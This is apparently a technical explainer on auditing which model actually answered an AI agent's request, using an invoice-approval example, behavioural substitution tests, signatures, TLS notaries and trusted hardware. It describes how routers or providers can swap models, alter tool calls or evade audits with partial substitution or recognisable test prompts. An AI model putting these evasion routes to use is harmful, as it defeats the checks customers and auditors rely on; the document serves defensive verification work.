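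Earlier turns can also show that a harness asked A-large-2 about the same invoice ten times, got nine refusals, and submitted the one approval. The record of that approval is genuine and names the right model, but the harness made the choice by discarding the refusals.

A signature cannot show whether a model used the documents in its request. It also cannot reveal the influence of a model that left no text in the records, such as when an employee asks it for advice and then types the instruction in their own words.

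The company could require every model that contributes to an approval to be on the family A list, but that would rule out using a cheap B model to sort the post. For a 4,800-euro invoice, a better rule is probably to send the verifier the request too and have it check that the request includes the original invoice and purchase order. That guarantees A-large-2 had the documents. To find out whether it reads them, the finance team can occasionally include a mismatched invoice in the agent's work, with payment disabled.

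| Failure in the invoice example | What the attacker must control | What catches it | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The router's "A-large-2" entry points to B-medium-1 | The router's configuration (or an engineer makes an innocent change) | Checking the deployment identifier against the configuration | Response headers and old configurations |
| A used record comes back with the same call | The harness, or copies of the record and response plus access to the verifier | The mark on used calls and the five-minute limit | A refusal in the verifier's log |
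| The call changes from 4,800 to 48,000 euros after signing | The harness or its connection to the verifier | Comparing the call with the signed response | Both amounts in the verifier's log |
| The turn avoids the proxy | The harness, a network route and a provider credential | Refusing calls without a record, and blocking direct connections | A request on the provider's bill that the proxy's log lacks |
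| The router changes the amount or the model | The router | A provider signature over the call and the model's name | The provider's own records, and perhaps odd token counts |
| A thief signs a false record | The proxy's private key | Requiring proof that the record is in the log | No matching log entry or provider request |
| The provider runs B-medium-1 as A-large-2 | Its own servers | Nothing in the record; only tests of behaviour or evidence from the hardware | The model's behaviour and the provider's internal records |
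| A-large-2 restates B-medium-1's decision | The harness or its prompts | Requiring the documents in the signed request, and rerunning it with a mismatch | The instruction in A's request, and B's turn if it used the proxy |
| The harness keeps asking until A-large-2 approves | The harness | Limiting the number of attempts per invoice | Earlier refusals in the proxy's log |

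## Testing whether a provider serves the model it names

If a provider runs B-medium-1 under the name A-large-2, the turn record for invoice F-2071 will look correct. But the two models behave differently, and an outside auditor can test for the difference. The auditor collects reference answers from a trusted copy of A-large-2, sends the same prompts to the provider with the same settings, and compares the answers. The trusted copy can be a downloaded model on the auditor's own computer or, if the provider is a reseller, the developer's official service.

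Auditors compare how often each answer comes up, because looking for identical answers doesn't work. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) switched off the randomness in two small open models and sent 100 prompts both to commercial services and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware arithmetic and in the providers' software.

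### Comparing two sets of answers

The test starts by assuming that the provider is honest. Cai and colleagues write this assumption, the null hypothesis, as

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

Here P_actual(y | x) is the probability that the provider's service answers prompt x with y, and P_spec(y | x) is the same probability for the named model. The auditor rejects H₀ if the answers differ by more than chance would explain. Most of the tests below aim for a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting an honest provider.

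A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel, k, which is a function that scores how similar two answers are. If a and a′ are two independent answers from the reference copy, b and b′ are two from the provider, and E means the average, then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

The first two terms measure how similar the answers from each source are to one another, and the last measures how similar they are across sources. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

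The simplest choice is the identity kernel, which scores 1 if two answers are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose a prompt offers two equally suitable tools for sending a message. The reference copy picks the first tool 70% of the time, and the provider's model picks it 50% of the time.

- Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.
- Two provider answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
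- One answer from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50.

MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

With this kernel, the formula always comes down to the sum of the squared differences in probability, here 0.2² + 0.2².

Whether an MMD² of 0.08 is large depends on the number of answers, so the auditor runs a permutation test. The auditor pools all the answers, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If the provider serves the model it names, both sets of answers come from the same distribution, so the original value should be typical of the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original.

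With 20 answers from each source, splits of 14 to 6 and 10 to 10 give an MMD² of 0.08, but about a third of the shuffles give at least that much, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. With 100 answers from each, splits of 70 to 30 and 50 to 50 give the same 0.08, but only about 6 shuffles in 1,000 reach it, so the auditor rejects H₀.

### An early comparison of methods

Cai and colleagues tried several methods, mostly on a substitute that is hard to detect, a quantized copy of the named model.

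| Method | What they tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | 500 questions each to four models and their 8-bit copies | Answers gave only the family and developer, and under 5% of questions about size or precision got a correct answer |
| A classifier trained on writing style | 10,000 training texts from each version | 49% to 52% correct, no better than a coin toss |
| MMD on the text | A kernel that counts matching tokens in the same positions | Under 20% detection for smaller models, and about 5% for larger ones when a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy |
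| Benchmark scores | Four standard tests | Nearly the same scores, for example 78.2% and 77.8% on general knowledge for Llama 3 70B |

A test with a 5% detection rate is no better than chance when its false-alarm rate is also 5%. Cai and colleagues also found that a system prompt can change the name a model gives for itself, which matches the result of the Aria test.

The invoice rule doesn't need to catch a quantized A-large-2, which still belongs to family A, so these results are less discouraging for the rule than they look. The same kind of style classifier had earlier been about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models of one series. Cai and colleagues found that internal values from the provider gave a much stronger signal than text, but many services don't release those values.

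### Comparing choices of tools

An accounts agent's responses may contain a tool call and hardly any prose, so a test that compares text has little to work with. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare the tool calls instead. Each of their 20 test situations contains a neutral request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that could each fulfil it. Models consistently prefer some of these tools to others, apparently because of their training. AgentProv shuffles the order of the tools and gives them descriptions of similar length, so that neither order nor length influences the choice.

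AgentProv collects 50 choices in each of 20 situations and applies the identity kernel and a permutation test. Wang and colleagues ran it on 36 open models, which form 630 pairs. It detected the difference in every pair and raised no false alarms when comparing each model with itself.

Two earlier tests also caught all 630 pairs. Model equality testing (MET) is the text version of MMD that Cai and colleagues had tried. The rank-based uniformity test (RUT) checks how an answer's likelihood ranks among answers from the reference model. AgentProv's advantage appeared when the researchers kept the model the same and added a system prompt, as many honest providers do. They tried three prompts on five models:

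| | False alarms in 15 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProv | 1 | 7% |
| RUT | 8 | 53% |
| MET | 10 | 67% |

A system prompt containing a single space made MET reject three of the five models. AgentProv's 7% rate is less certain than the ranking because it comes from only fifteen trials, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

Wang and colleagues then tested nine endpoints on OpenRouter. AgentProv accepted seven, RUT two and MET one. Nobody outside the providers knows which results were right. Five of the nine endpoints counted more input tokens than the researchers had sent, which suggests hidden system prompts, and AgentProv accepted four of those five. This is consistent with MET and RUT rejecting endpoints because of the prompts, but doesn't prove it.

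Imitating a model's tool preferences was difficult. Wang and colleagues gave cheaper OpenAI models a description of a more expensive model's choices, and even examples of those choices, but AgentProv still rejected the cheaper models. A small open model fine-tuned on a larger one's choices passed the test only in the situations used for training.

Using the cheaper model for only some requests was simpler and escaped detection. AgentProv did not detect the substitution when GPT-4o-mini answered half of the requests sold as GPT-4o, or when GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of those sold as GPT-5.4.

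### Substituting only some requests

Suppose the provider sends a random 10% of requests to B-medium-1. The chance that n requests include at least one substituted answer is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For 29 requests this is

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

With 29 requests, the auditor has a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer from the wrong model, but may not be able to recognise it. The answers are unlabelled, and the roughly three that come from B-medium-1 may look ordinary.

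Tests that compare whole distributions are poor at detecting a provider that substitutes another model on only some requests. In the two-tool example, a 10% mixture would pick the first tool 68% of the time instead of 70%. The squared MMD falls from 0.08 under full substitution to 0.0008, because cutting each difference to a tenth cuts its square to a hundredth. To catch the substitution four times out of five, the auditor would need roughly 90 answers from each source at full substitution and about 8,400 at 10%.

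Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a study from October, look for individual answers that the named model would be unlikely to write. The auditor needs the model's weights and proceeds as follows:

1. It sends 200 different prompts to the provider and collects one answer to each.
2. It runs each answer through its own copy of the named model and calculates how surprising each token is, given the text before it.
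3. It calculates a score for the whole answer, z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²). Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ is the average surprise the model would expect there, and σₜ² is the variance.
4. It finds the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero.
5. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are too many.

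Step 4 deals with honest providers that use unusual settings, which tend to shift all the scores together. A substitute model instead adds a few odd answers to an otherwise normal batch. The threshold in step 5 comes from running the named model locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. It ranged from 5 to 8 out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses. They checked for false alarms on 26 ordinary endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and 9 serving Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate for any of these endpoints was 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from their own copy of the named model. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, 200 requests were enough to catch at least 69% of the mixtures in 13 of 16 settings. On the short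 answers, adapted versions of MET and RUT caught none of the main substitutes at that rate.

How well the test worked depended heavily on the substitute. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B, with 10% of 200 requests substituted:

| Substitute | Caught with answers of up to 30 tokens | Caught with answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from another company's service | 33% | 69% |
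| Previous release, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Sibling with a different internal design | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 100% | 100% |

The zero reveals a serious blind spot. Even when the previous release from the developer's platform wrote a quarter of the long answers, the test caught at most 7% of the mixtures. That would be a problem for a company that allows only tested versions. A rule about model families is easier to check, because in all six settings where the substitute came from another family, the test caught at least 99% of the mixtures at 10% substitution.

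*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that doesn't require the model's weights. The auditor asks for random digits or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. A pilot on known models first determines how many requests the audit needs, a number roughly inversely proportional to the share of requests answered by a substitute model. On pairs of models that the pilot could distinguish, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. It can also estimate the substituted share to within about four percentage points if the substitute is one of the models it has already sampled.

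### Audits of resold models

Some services resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer them, without disclosing how they get it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. They found 17 of them whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025 they audited three of the more popular ones, testing eight models on each.

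A fingerprinting tool called LLMmap matched the answers from 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the one named. Answers from another three matched the named model only loosely. When the researchers tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of the cases where the named model was served and missed 5% of the substitutions, so errors at that rate couldn't account for 11 mismatches.

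The alternative names LLMmap suggested are less reliable than its findings of a mismatch. It matched the models that two services sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model as small as GLM-4-9B should do much worse, so it seems safer to conclude only that the models were not GPT-5. LLMmap also matched four of the 11 failures to a larger or newer model than the one sold, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller has no obvious reason to make that substitution.

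Passing the test didn't guarantee normal performance either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its name at all three services, but it scored about 37% there on medical exam questions, against 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with reduced reasoning to save money, but they couldn't confirm this.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial routers with 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography, each asked five times. They trained classifiers on answers from the official services, then measured the share of each router's answers that the classifiers assigned to the named model. For GPT-5, the official service scored 97%. Of the nine routers that offered the model, five scored 89% or more, and the other four scored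 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%. A score of 48% could mean that the router used a different model for about half of the requests, or that it changed all of them in some way that confused the classifiers.

These failure rates are far higher than in *Forty Questions*, where nearly every endpoint matched its name. The studies used different tests and looked at different sellers. Zhang and colleagues excluded OpenRouter and other services that disclose where they send requests, so a company that buys from a provider with a public address and a contract shouldn't assume a 46% chance of getting the wrong model.

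### What a failed test means

If 50 of 1,000 endpoints substitute models, a test that catches all 50 but has a 7% false-alarm rate would also flag about 67 of the other 950. Fewer than half of the flagged endpoints would then be substituting models.

If false alarms happened at random, a second test would cut the 70 to about 5. But often the cause is a permanent feature of the service. One endpoint in Mei and colleagues' study openly adds its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of simulated audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Repeating the test on that endpoint would only make an auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

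Differences in precision and software can also cause a test to fail. IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin attribute this to quantization and differences in the code that runs the model. The customer may well want to know about those differences, but they aren't a change of model family. A failed test is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but a good reason to ask the provider about its system prompts, precision and settings.

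### Closed models and the missing reference copy

An auditor can't use API-TAIL on a closed model because it requires downloading the weights. Tests that need only the model's answers can still check resellers, using the developer's own service as the reference. AgentProv, for example, told nine OpenAI models apart and accepted OpenRouter's version of each as a match for OpenAI's.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very cheap way to test whether a reseller serves the model it names. The auditor uses five short prompts that ask the model to pick from a fixed set of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. For each prompt, the auditor collects 1,000 reference answers once, then 50 answers from the reseller for each audit. The researchers tested 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each one for every other.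 For the four models they tested with different numbers of requests, 250 requests gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and each set of reference answers cost less than a dollar.

Five fixed prompts are also easy to recognise. A reseller could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The auditor can make this harder by writing new prompts, but has to collect new reference answers each time.

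None of this helps if the company buys A-large-2 directly from its developer and suspects the developer, because the auditor has only the developer's version to compare with. The auditor could save answers today and repeat the test next month, which might reveal a change but wouldn't show which model was running at the start. If a cloud company also hosts the model, the auditor could compare the two services. Agreement would be evidence only if the cloud company runs its own copy rather than forwarding requests to the developer.

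### Why a clean test can't certify one approval

A clean result covers only the answers the auditor collected during the test. The invoice rule concerns a single turn, the approval at 14:07 on 12 March, and the provider may have changed its service between the test and that turn. When Wu and colleagues retested routers, the results for some had changed within weeks.

Small amounts of substitution can also go unnoticed. Mei and colleagues did not test substitution rates below 5%. If a provider substituted 1% of requests and passed the test, about ten of the next 1,000 approvals would come from the wrong model. The provider could also choose to substitute only short, routine requests, such as invoice approvals, where a customer is least likely to notice a difference.

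The auditor could instead use step 3 of API-TAIL to score the response that approved F-2071, but would learn little from it. A single high score is weak evidence because a batch of 200 honest answers may contain five to eight with scores above 3. A low score is even weaker evidence because the response is mostly a tool call that either model could have written.

Testing a provider is still worthwhile, because one that passes repeatedly is more likely to be reporting its models honestly in general. The company should spread the tests over the whole month and make the prompts look like ordinary invoices, so that the provider can't tell when it is being tested.

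## Getting evidence from the provider, the connection or the hardware

Behavioural tests can't show for certain which model approved invoice F-2071, so the auditor needs evidence created during the turn by someone other than the company. The provider could sign its response, an outside party could take part in the encrypted connection, or special hardware could report which software was handling the request.

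### Signatures that only the provider can check

Two large developers already attach something called a signature to their models' responses. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block of Claude's reasoning has a `signature` field containing an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. After running a tool call, the harness sends the block back unchanged with the result, and Anthropic's server decrypts the field to recover the reasoning. On the newest Claude models, the readable part of the block is empty by default, so the harness can't read the reasoning it stores. AWS's *Thinking encryption*, which covers Claude models on Amazon's cloud, says the service also uses the field to verify that Claude generated the block.

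Google's *Thought signatures* describes a similar field for Gemini. When a Gemini 3 model calls a tool, the call carries a signature, and Google's service rejects the next request if the harness leaves the signature out. If the model calls several tools at once, only the first call has a signature, so a response approving two invoices would have none on the second approval.

Neither field lets an outside auditor verify provenance, because the check takes place on the provider's servers. Ansari classes both as evidence of continuity, meaning that the provider can recognise its own earlier output and detect changes to it.

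An auditor might try to use the provider's service as a checking tool, by sending it a saved block and seeing whether it objects. With Gemini this fails because Google publishes two dummy values that switch the check off, for developers who need to include tool calls from another model or from ordinary code. The service can therefore accept a conversation containing a call that Gemini never made. (If the auditor finds a dummy value in a stored request, that is a useful clue that the call came from somewhere else.)

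According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), reasoning blocks from several recent Claude models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If an unlinked account sends a block from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the service drops the block and answers anyway, so a successful request from the auditor's own account is not evidence of which model made the decision.

The company could instead resend the conversation from its own account while the auditor watches. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the harness sends back a reasoning block after editing the instructions, the tool list or a message that came before the block. If the model accepts the conversation, that is some evidence that nobody rewrote it before that block. An error would be some evidence of tampering, but signatures also sometimes fail for innocent reasons. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026)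 records several hours in January when responses from one platform offering Claude could cause errors if a harness sent them to another.

Keeping these encrypted fields takes no extra work, since they are part of the response and the turn record already contains the response's hash. In a serious dispute, the provider might be willing to decrypt a field and confirm that it was genuine.

### A seal that anyone could check

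Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a signature that outsiders could verify. The design, a draft from August, borrows from email, where a receiving server can check whether a message really came from the domain it claims. It would work like this for the invoice:

1. The proxy generates a random number for the request and sends it along.
2. The provider hashes the request exactly as it arrived.
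3. The model produces its response.
4. The provider signs the model's name, its own identity, the random number, the request hash, the time and the bytes of the response. The result is the seal.
5. The verifier looks up the provider's public key in the Serving Register, a signed list of each provider's keys, addresses and models, and checks the seal with it.

The random number is a nonce. If the request hash doesn't match, the verifier reports the change but doesn't reject the response, because the company's own gateway may have removed bank details from the request.

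A signature scheme like this has an obvious weakness while most providers don't sign. A router could delete the seal, and the response would look like an ordinary unsigned one. Flores's answer is a public record in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names. The record for an invented provider might read:

`v=airp1; e=provider-a; r=(register's address); p=all; k=Ur9d…`

With `p=all`, the provider promises to seal every response, so a verifier that finds this promise treats a missing seal as a failure. If an attacker blocks the DNS lookup, the verifier uses the copy of the promise in the register instead of assuming that the provider made none.

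The `k` part is a hash of the provider's public keys. Someone who stole the register's signing key could list false keys for the provider, but those keys wouldn't match the hash. A forger would therefore need to control both the register and the provider's domain.

Suppose a router sells A-large-2 but secretly forwards the request to B-medium-1, which an honest provider runs. Flores points out that the router has three choices. It can drop the seal, which the verifier will notice if the provider has promised to seal everything. It can try to forge a seal, which it can't do without the provider's key. Or it can pass on the real seal, which names B-medium-1.

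The seal is still valid if the provider lies about the model. Flores's draft offers no way to detect such a lie, so the seal would help only in a later dispute.

When a response is streamed in pieces, the provider and the verifier need a rule for which pieces the seal covers. The draft's two sample rules cover only the text meant for the reader, not the arguments of tool calls. Under either rule, a router could change a tool call approving 4,800 euros to one approving 48,000 without breaking the seal. The accounts agent has little reason to stream an invoice approval, so it can avoid this by requesting the response in one piece, which the seal covers in full.

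The scheme adds almost no delay, because the provider signs when the model finishes and doesn't have to hold back any of the response. The proxy would store the seal in the turn record beside the reported model. It should also save the register as it stood that day and the result of the check. A provider can later declare a key compromised, which invalidates every seal made with it. An outsider can't tell whether the key was really stolen or the provider is using theft as an excuse.

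For now there are no signed responses to store. In August, Flores said that no production register was operating, and knew of no provider that signed its responses. The verification software existed, but Flores had tested it only with a mock provider. Ansari found no certificates for individual outputs in the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI can force a tool call to match a set format, but that involves no signature.

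### Why a recorded connection convinces only its participants

If the provider won't sign its responses, the company might hope to use the TLS encryption that already protects them. The provider's server proves its identity with a certificate at the start of its connection with the proxy, so the proxy could seemingly record the encrypted traffic and show it to the auditor.

The proxy can't use its TLS connection to prove to an auditor that a response came from the server. The proxy and the server agree on a set of secret keys, and each message after the handshake carries a short code computed from its contents and those keys. A valid code is enough for the proxy to confirm that the server wrote the response, because only the two of them hold the keys and the proxy didn't write it. But the proxy could have used the same keys to write a fake response naming A-large-2 and compute a valid code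 for it, so the auditor can't tell from the code which of them wrote the response.

A notary fixes this by ensuring that the client's side never holds the full set of keys while the connection is open. The client is whichever program connects to the provider, such as the proxy or the harness.

1. The client and the notary carry out the client's side of the connection together, each holding part of the secret. They use multi-party computation, a technique that lets two computers calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other.
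2. The server sees an ordinary connection and needs no new software.
3. The client can read the response, but the notary sees only encrypted data.
4. When the exchange ends, the notary signs a commitment to it, which works like a sealed envelope that the client can open in parts.
5. The client shows the auditor the model's name and the tool call, and keeps its password for the provider's service hidden.
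6. The auditor checks these parts against the notary's signature and confirms which server sent them.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI agents. Each agent has an identity document listing its model, the provider's address and the notary's public key. A verifier compares each notarised exchange with the document, so the company running the agent can't secretly use a different provider or edit the response.

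The test used small messages, a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte response. Another test covered a less resource-intensive option, a proxy inside trusted hardware that reads the traffic and attests to it.

| Model | Direct call | Proxy in trusted hardware | Notary, first message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
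| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The notary slows each call more as a conversation gets longer, because the agent resends the whole conversation with each request and the notary has to process all of it. The size of the model makes little difference. Grigor and colleagues report that a call with the notary typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. That is fair for a whole conversation with Claude Haiku 4.5, where 32 messages averaged about 4.2 seconds each, or 2.3 times the direct call, but it is too optimistic for the end of a long conversation. By the 32nd message, four of the five models took more than three times as long as a direct call, and Ministral 3B took nearly eight times as long.

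This is practical for an invoice because only the turn containing the approval needs a notary, and the notary added about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds to the first message. A real request with an invoice and a purchase order would be larger than 500 bytes, so the delay would be longer. The request might also exceed the notary's size limit. The public notary in these tests accepted at most 4 kilobytes sent and 16 kilobytes received per session, while the researchers' own notary accepted up to 64 kilobytes each way.

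Preparation also takes time. With a single long connection, the set-up took 9.8 seconds for six messages, the most the notary could handle. The researchers instead opened a short new connection for each message while the previous one was still running, which cut the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds.

The hardware proxy is much faster, adding about 1% to 20% to the time taken, but it decrypts everything that passes through it. If the hardware's security fails, the proxy's owner can read the company's invoices and passwords. Grigor and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for public data. Their demonstration agent, which trades on financial markets, fetches prices through the hardware proxy and gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5 through a notary. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds when they tried the hardware proxy for decisions as well.

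The auditor has to trust the notary not to collude with the company. If the company runs the notary itself, it holds both halves of the secret and the proof is worthless. Several organisations could share the notary's role, or the notary could run in trusted hardware. Using trusted hardware lengthened a 32-message session from 136 to 152 seconds.

VET also doesn't prevent reuse, so a company could present an old proof as a new one. For the invoice, the auditor could supply a fresh nonce and require it to appear in the notarised request. The marks on used calls and the limit on attempts per invoice would still be needed.

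The more serious limit is that the notary proves only what the server at the other end of the connection sent. If the proxy connects to a router, that server is the router. With a direct connection, the notary proves that the provider reported A-large-2. VET assumes that the provider is honest, so it gives the same result if the provider actually ran B-medium-1. The turn record could include the notary's proof so that the auditor doesn't have to trust the proxy's key, but the proof doesn't help the auditor establish which model the provider ran.

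### What trusted hardware measures

Trusted hardware can supply evidence about what is running inside a provider's computer. It is a feature of some processors that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and administrators, in an area often called an enclave.

Isolation alone doesn't show an outsider which program is inside. That takes three more elements:

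- **Measurement.** When the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of it.
- **Quote.** The hardware issues a signed statement containing the measurement. The signature traces back to a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The program can add a few bytes of its own, such as the verifier's nonce and a hash of the certificate it uses for encrypted connections.
- **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and confirms that the nonce is fresh and that debugging is off. It then sends data only over a connection that uses the certificate in the quote.

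Without the added certificate, a dishonest operator could fetch a real quote from one machine and handle the customer's request on another.

The verifier also needs to know what measurement to expect. The hash is useful only if someone has read the program's source code, compiled it, and got the same hash. Even then, the quote identifies the program but doesn't show that it's safe, because a faulty program also gets a valid quote.

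A provider's serving program and its model are usually separate. The program starts first, then reads the weights from a file that may be hundreds of gigabytes in size. If the hardware measures only the program, the quote is the same whether that file contains A-large-2 or B-medium-1, so an auditor could verify every signature without learning anything about the model.

To close this gap, the program has to hash the weights as it loads them and put the result in the quote, or reject any file that doesn't match a hash in its own code. The developer also has to publish the hash of A-large-2 so that the auditor has a reference to compare against. This shows only which weights the program loaded, so if it loaded two models, the auditor still needs to know which one handled the request.

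Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a model this way takes 1 to 1.3 times as long as normal. Zero-knowledge proofs, which rely on mathematics instead of hardware, are far slower. Ansari found the necessary parts on sale, including protected virtual machines from Google and Nvidia graphics processors that support confidential computing, but none of the four companies offered customers a quote with their model responses. Ansari attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that it could take two to three years for customers to get this feature.

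### A router that can't read the traffic

Trusted hardware is easier to use for a router than for a model, because a router has no weights. Xie and colleagues, having pointed out that an ordinary router can read and alter everything that passes through it, built AEGIS, a router that can't do either. It runs in a protected area of Amazon's cloud.

The router has two parts. The protected part receives the request, passes it to the provider and returns the response, without changing a byte of either. The other part handles everything else, such as customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account, and has no access to the text. The protected part is only 851 lines of code, so a customer could realistically read it all.

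A small program on the customer's side checks the quote before it sends anything, and it doesn't send the request if the check fails. Xie and colleagues contrast this with services that provide their proof along with the response, when a dishonest router would already have the customer's data. The permitted destinations are part of the measured code, so the operator can choose among them but can't add one.

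The researchers then tried four attacks on an ordinary router and on AEGIS. On the ordinary router, they rewrote a tool call, swapped a software package for a malicious one with a similar name, made changes only when a certain trigger appeared, and collected secrets. AEGIS blocked all four attacks. In another test, the operator's side named a different model from the one in the customer's request. The protected part of AEGIS ignored the operator's choice and sent the request as written.

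That last result would have stopped the router from replacing A-large-2 with A-small-2 in the original invoice story. It also means that this router can't offer fallback to another model as a service. It can try another account after a failure, but if the company wants a different model, the harness has to send a new request naming it.

The protection adds little delay to ordinary requests. The median delay for a small request was 5.7 milliseconds, of which 2.0 came from the protected hardware and the checking program. Starting a session took another 12 milliseconds. Large requests had longer delays, with a median of 52 milliseconds at 1 megabyte and 183 at 4 megabytes, which might matter for scanned invoices. All 300 test requests to OpenAI, OpenRouter and Google's Gemini service succeeded.

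Because the design relies on someone reading the code, Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. One of the two that Codex missed let the operator control the model named in the request, which is the fault an auditor of model identity would care about. Finding ten planted faults in a small program is an easy test, and the researchers don't claim it proves the code is safe.

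AEGIS protects the live connection but doesn't issue a signed receipt for each response, which is a disadvantage for an auditor who arrives months later. The company's proxy could do the checking and save the quote with the turn record, but the quote covers the program and its certificate, not the approval of 4,800 euros. The auditor would still rely on the proxy for what the response contained. Xie and colleagues suggest that receipts could be added for customers who need to check responses offline.

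### Controlling which servers can open the weights

Some designs link the weights to trusted hardware for a different reason, to prevent theft. The developer encrypts the weights, and a separate service releases the decryption key only to a server that proves it is running approved software.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes related research, in which a small program called a loader decrypts the data and passes it to the chips that run the model. A security chip measures each stage as the loader's machine starts up, and a keyserver checks these measurements before it releases any keys. The loader runs only code that Anthropic's build system has signed, and code must be reviewed by several engineers before it is signed.

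The aim is to keep the weights and customers' data secret, and the post doesn't propose giving customers proof of which model answered. The loader isn't designed around a particular model either. But a keyserver like this would hold information about which machines had received the key to which weights, and that could be useful evidence if outsiders could see it. At present, Anthropic's own keyserver would determine which software is trusted. Anthropic says it is exploring having other parties check the code and run independent keyservers, but describes the work as early.

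Weight Custody Manifests come closer to what the auditor needs, because they name the weights. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, a post from September 2026, explains this proposed format for developers who want customers to run a confidential model on their own servers. Suppose the developer of A-large-2 licensed it to the company in this way:

1. The developer and the organisation holding the key sign a manifest. It identifies the weights of A-large-2 and lists the measurements of the serving programs that may use them.
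2. The company's server asks for the key, and the key service replies with a one-time challenge.
3. The server returns a quote that includes the challenge and a temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, there is evidence from the graphics processor too.
4. The service compares the measurement with the list in the manifest.
5. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only that server can open it.
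6. The server has to renew its permission regularly. If it doesn't, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

In the post's demonstration, the service released the key to a program with an approved measurement and withheld it from one with a changed measurement. This tested little beyond the decision rule, because the quotes were synthetic, the key was a placeholder and no model was involved. The specification hasn't reached version 1.0.

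The turn record could include the manifest's hash and the server's quote. Together they would show that the company's server was running an approved program and had permission to open A-large-2. They wouldn't show that A-large-2 approved the invoice, because the same server could also hold B-medium-1, which might not need a key. For the record to show that, the approved program would have to refuse other models or sign each response together with the hash of the weights that produced it. The Agentic AI Foundation post gives a similar warning about keeping the weights secret. If an approved program has a function for exporting them, the hardware will protect the program while it does so.

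### When the suspect owns the machine

All of this depends on the hardware keeping its signing keys secret. Someone who extracted a key could forge quotes, and Grigor and colleagues warn that trusted hardware remains vulnerable to such attacks. Xie and colleagues exclude physical attacks from AEGIS's threat model, and Anthropic says it would rely on its computing suppliers for physical security.

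How much this matters depends on who has access to the machine. The operator of an AEGIS router rents its computer from Amazon and can't open it up, but a provider that owns its data centre can open its own machines. If the auditor suspects that provider of running B-medium-1 under the name A-large-2, a quote from the provider's hardware is weaker evidence because the provider has physical access to it.

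Hardware attestation is still worth having, because a dishonest provider would have to tamper with a server and sign false quotes, which takes more effort and more people than changing the model's name in a settings file. The evidence would be stronger if the provider rented its servers from a company with nothing to gain from the lie, though the auditor would then have to trust that company.

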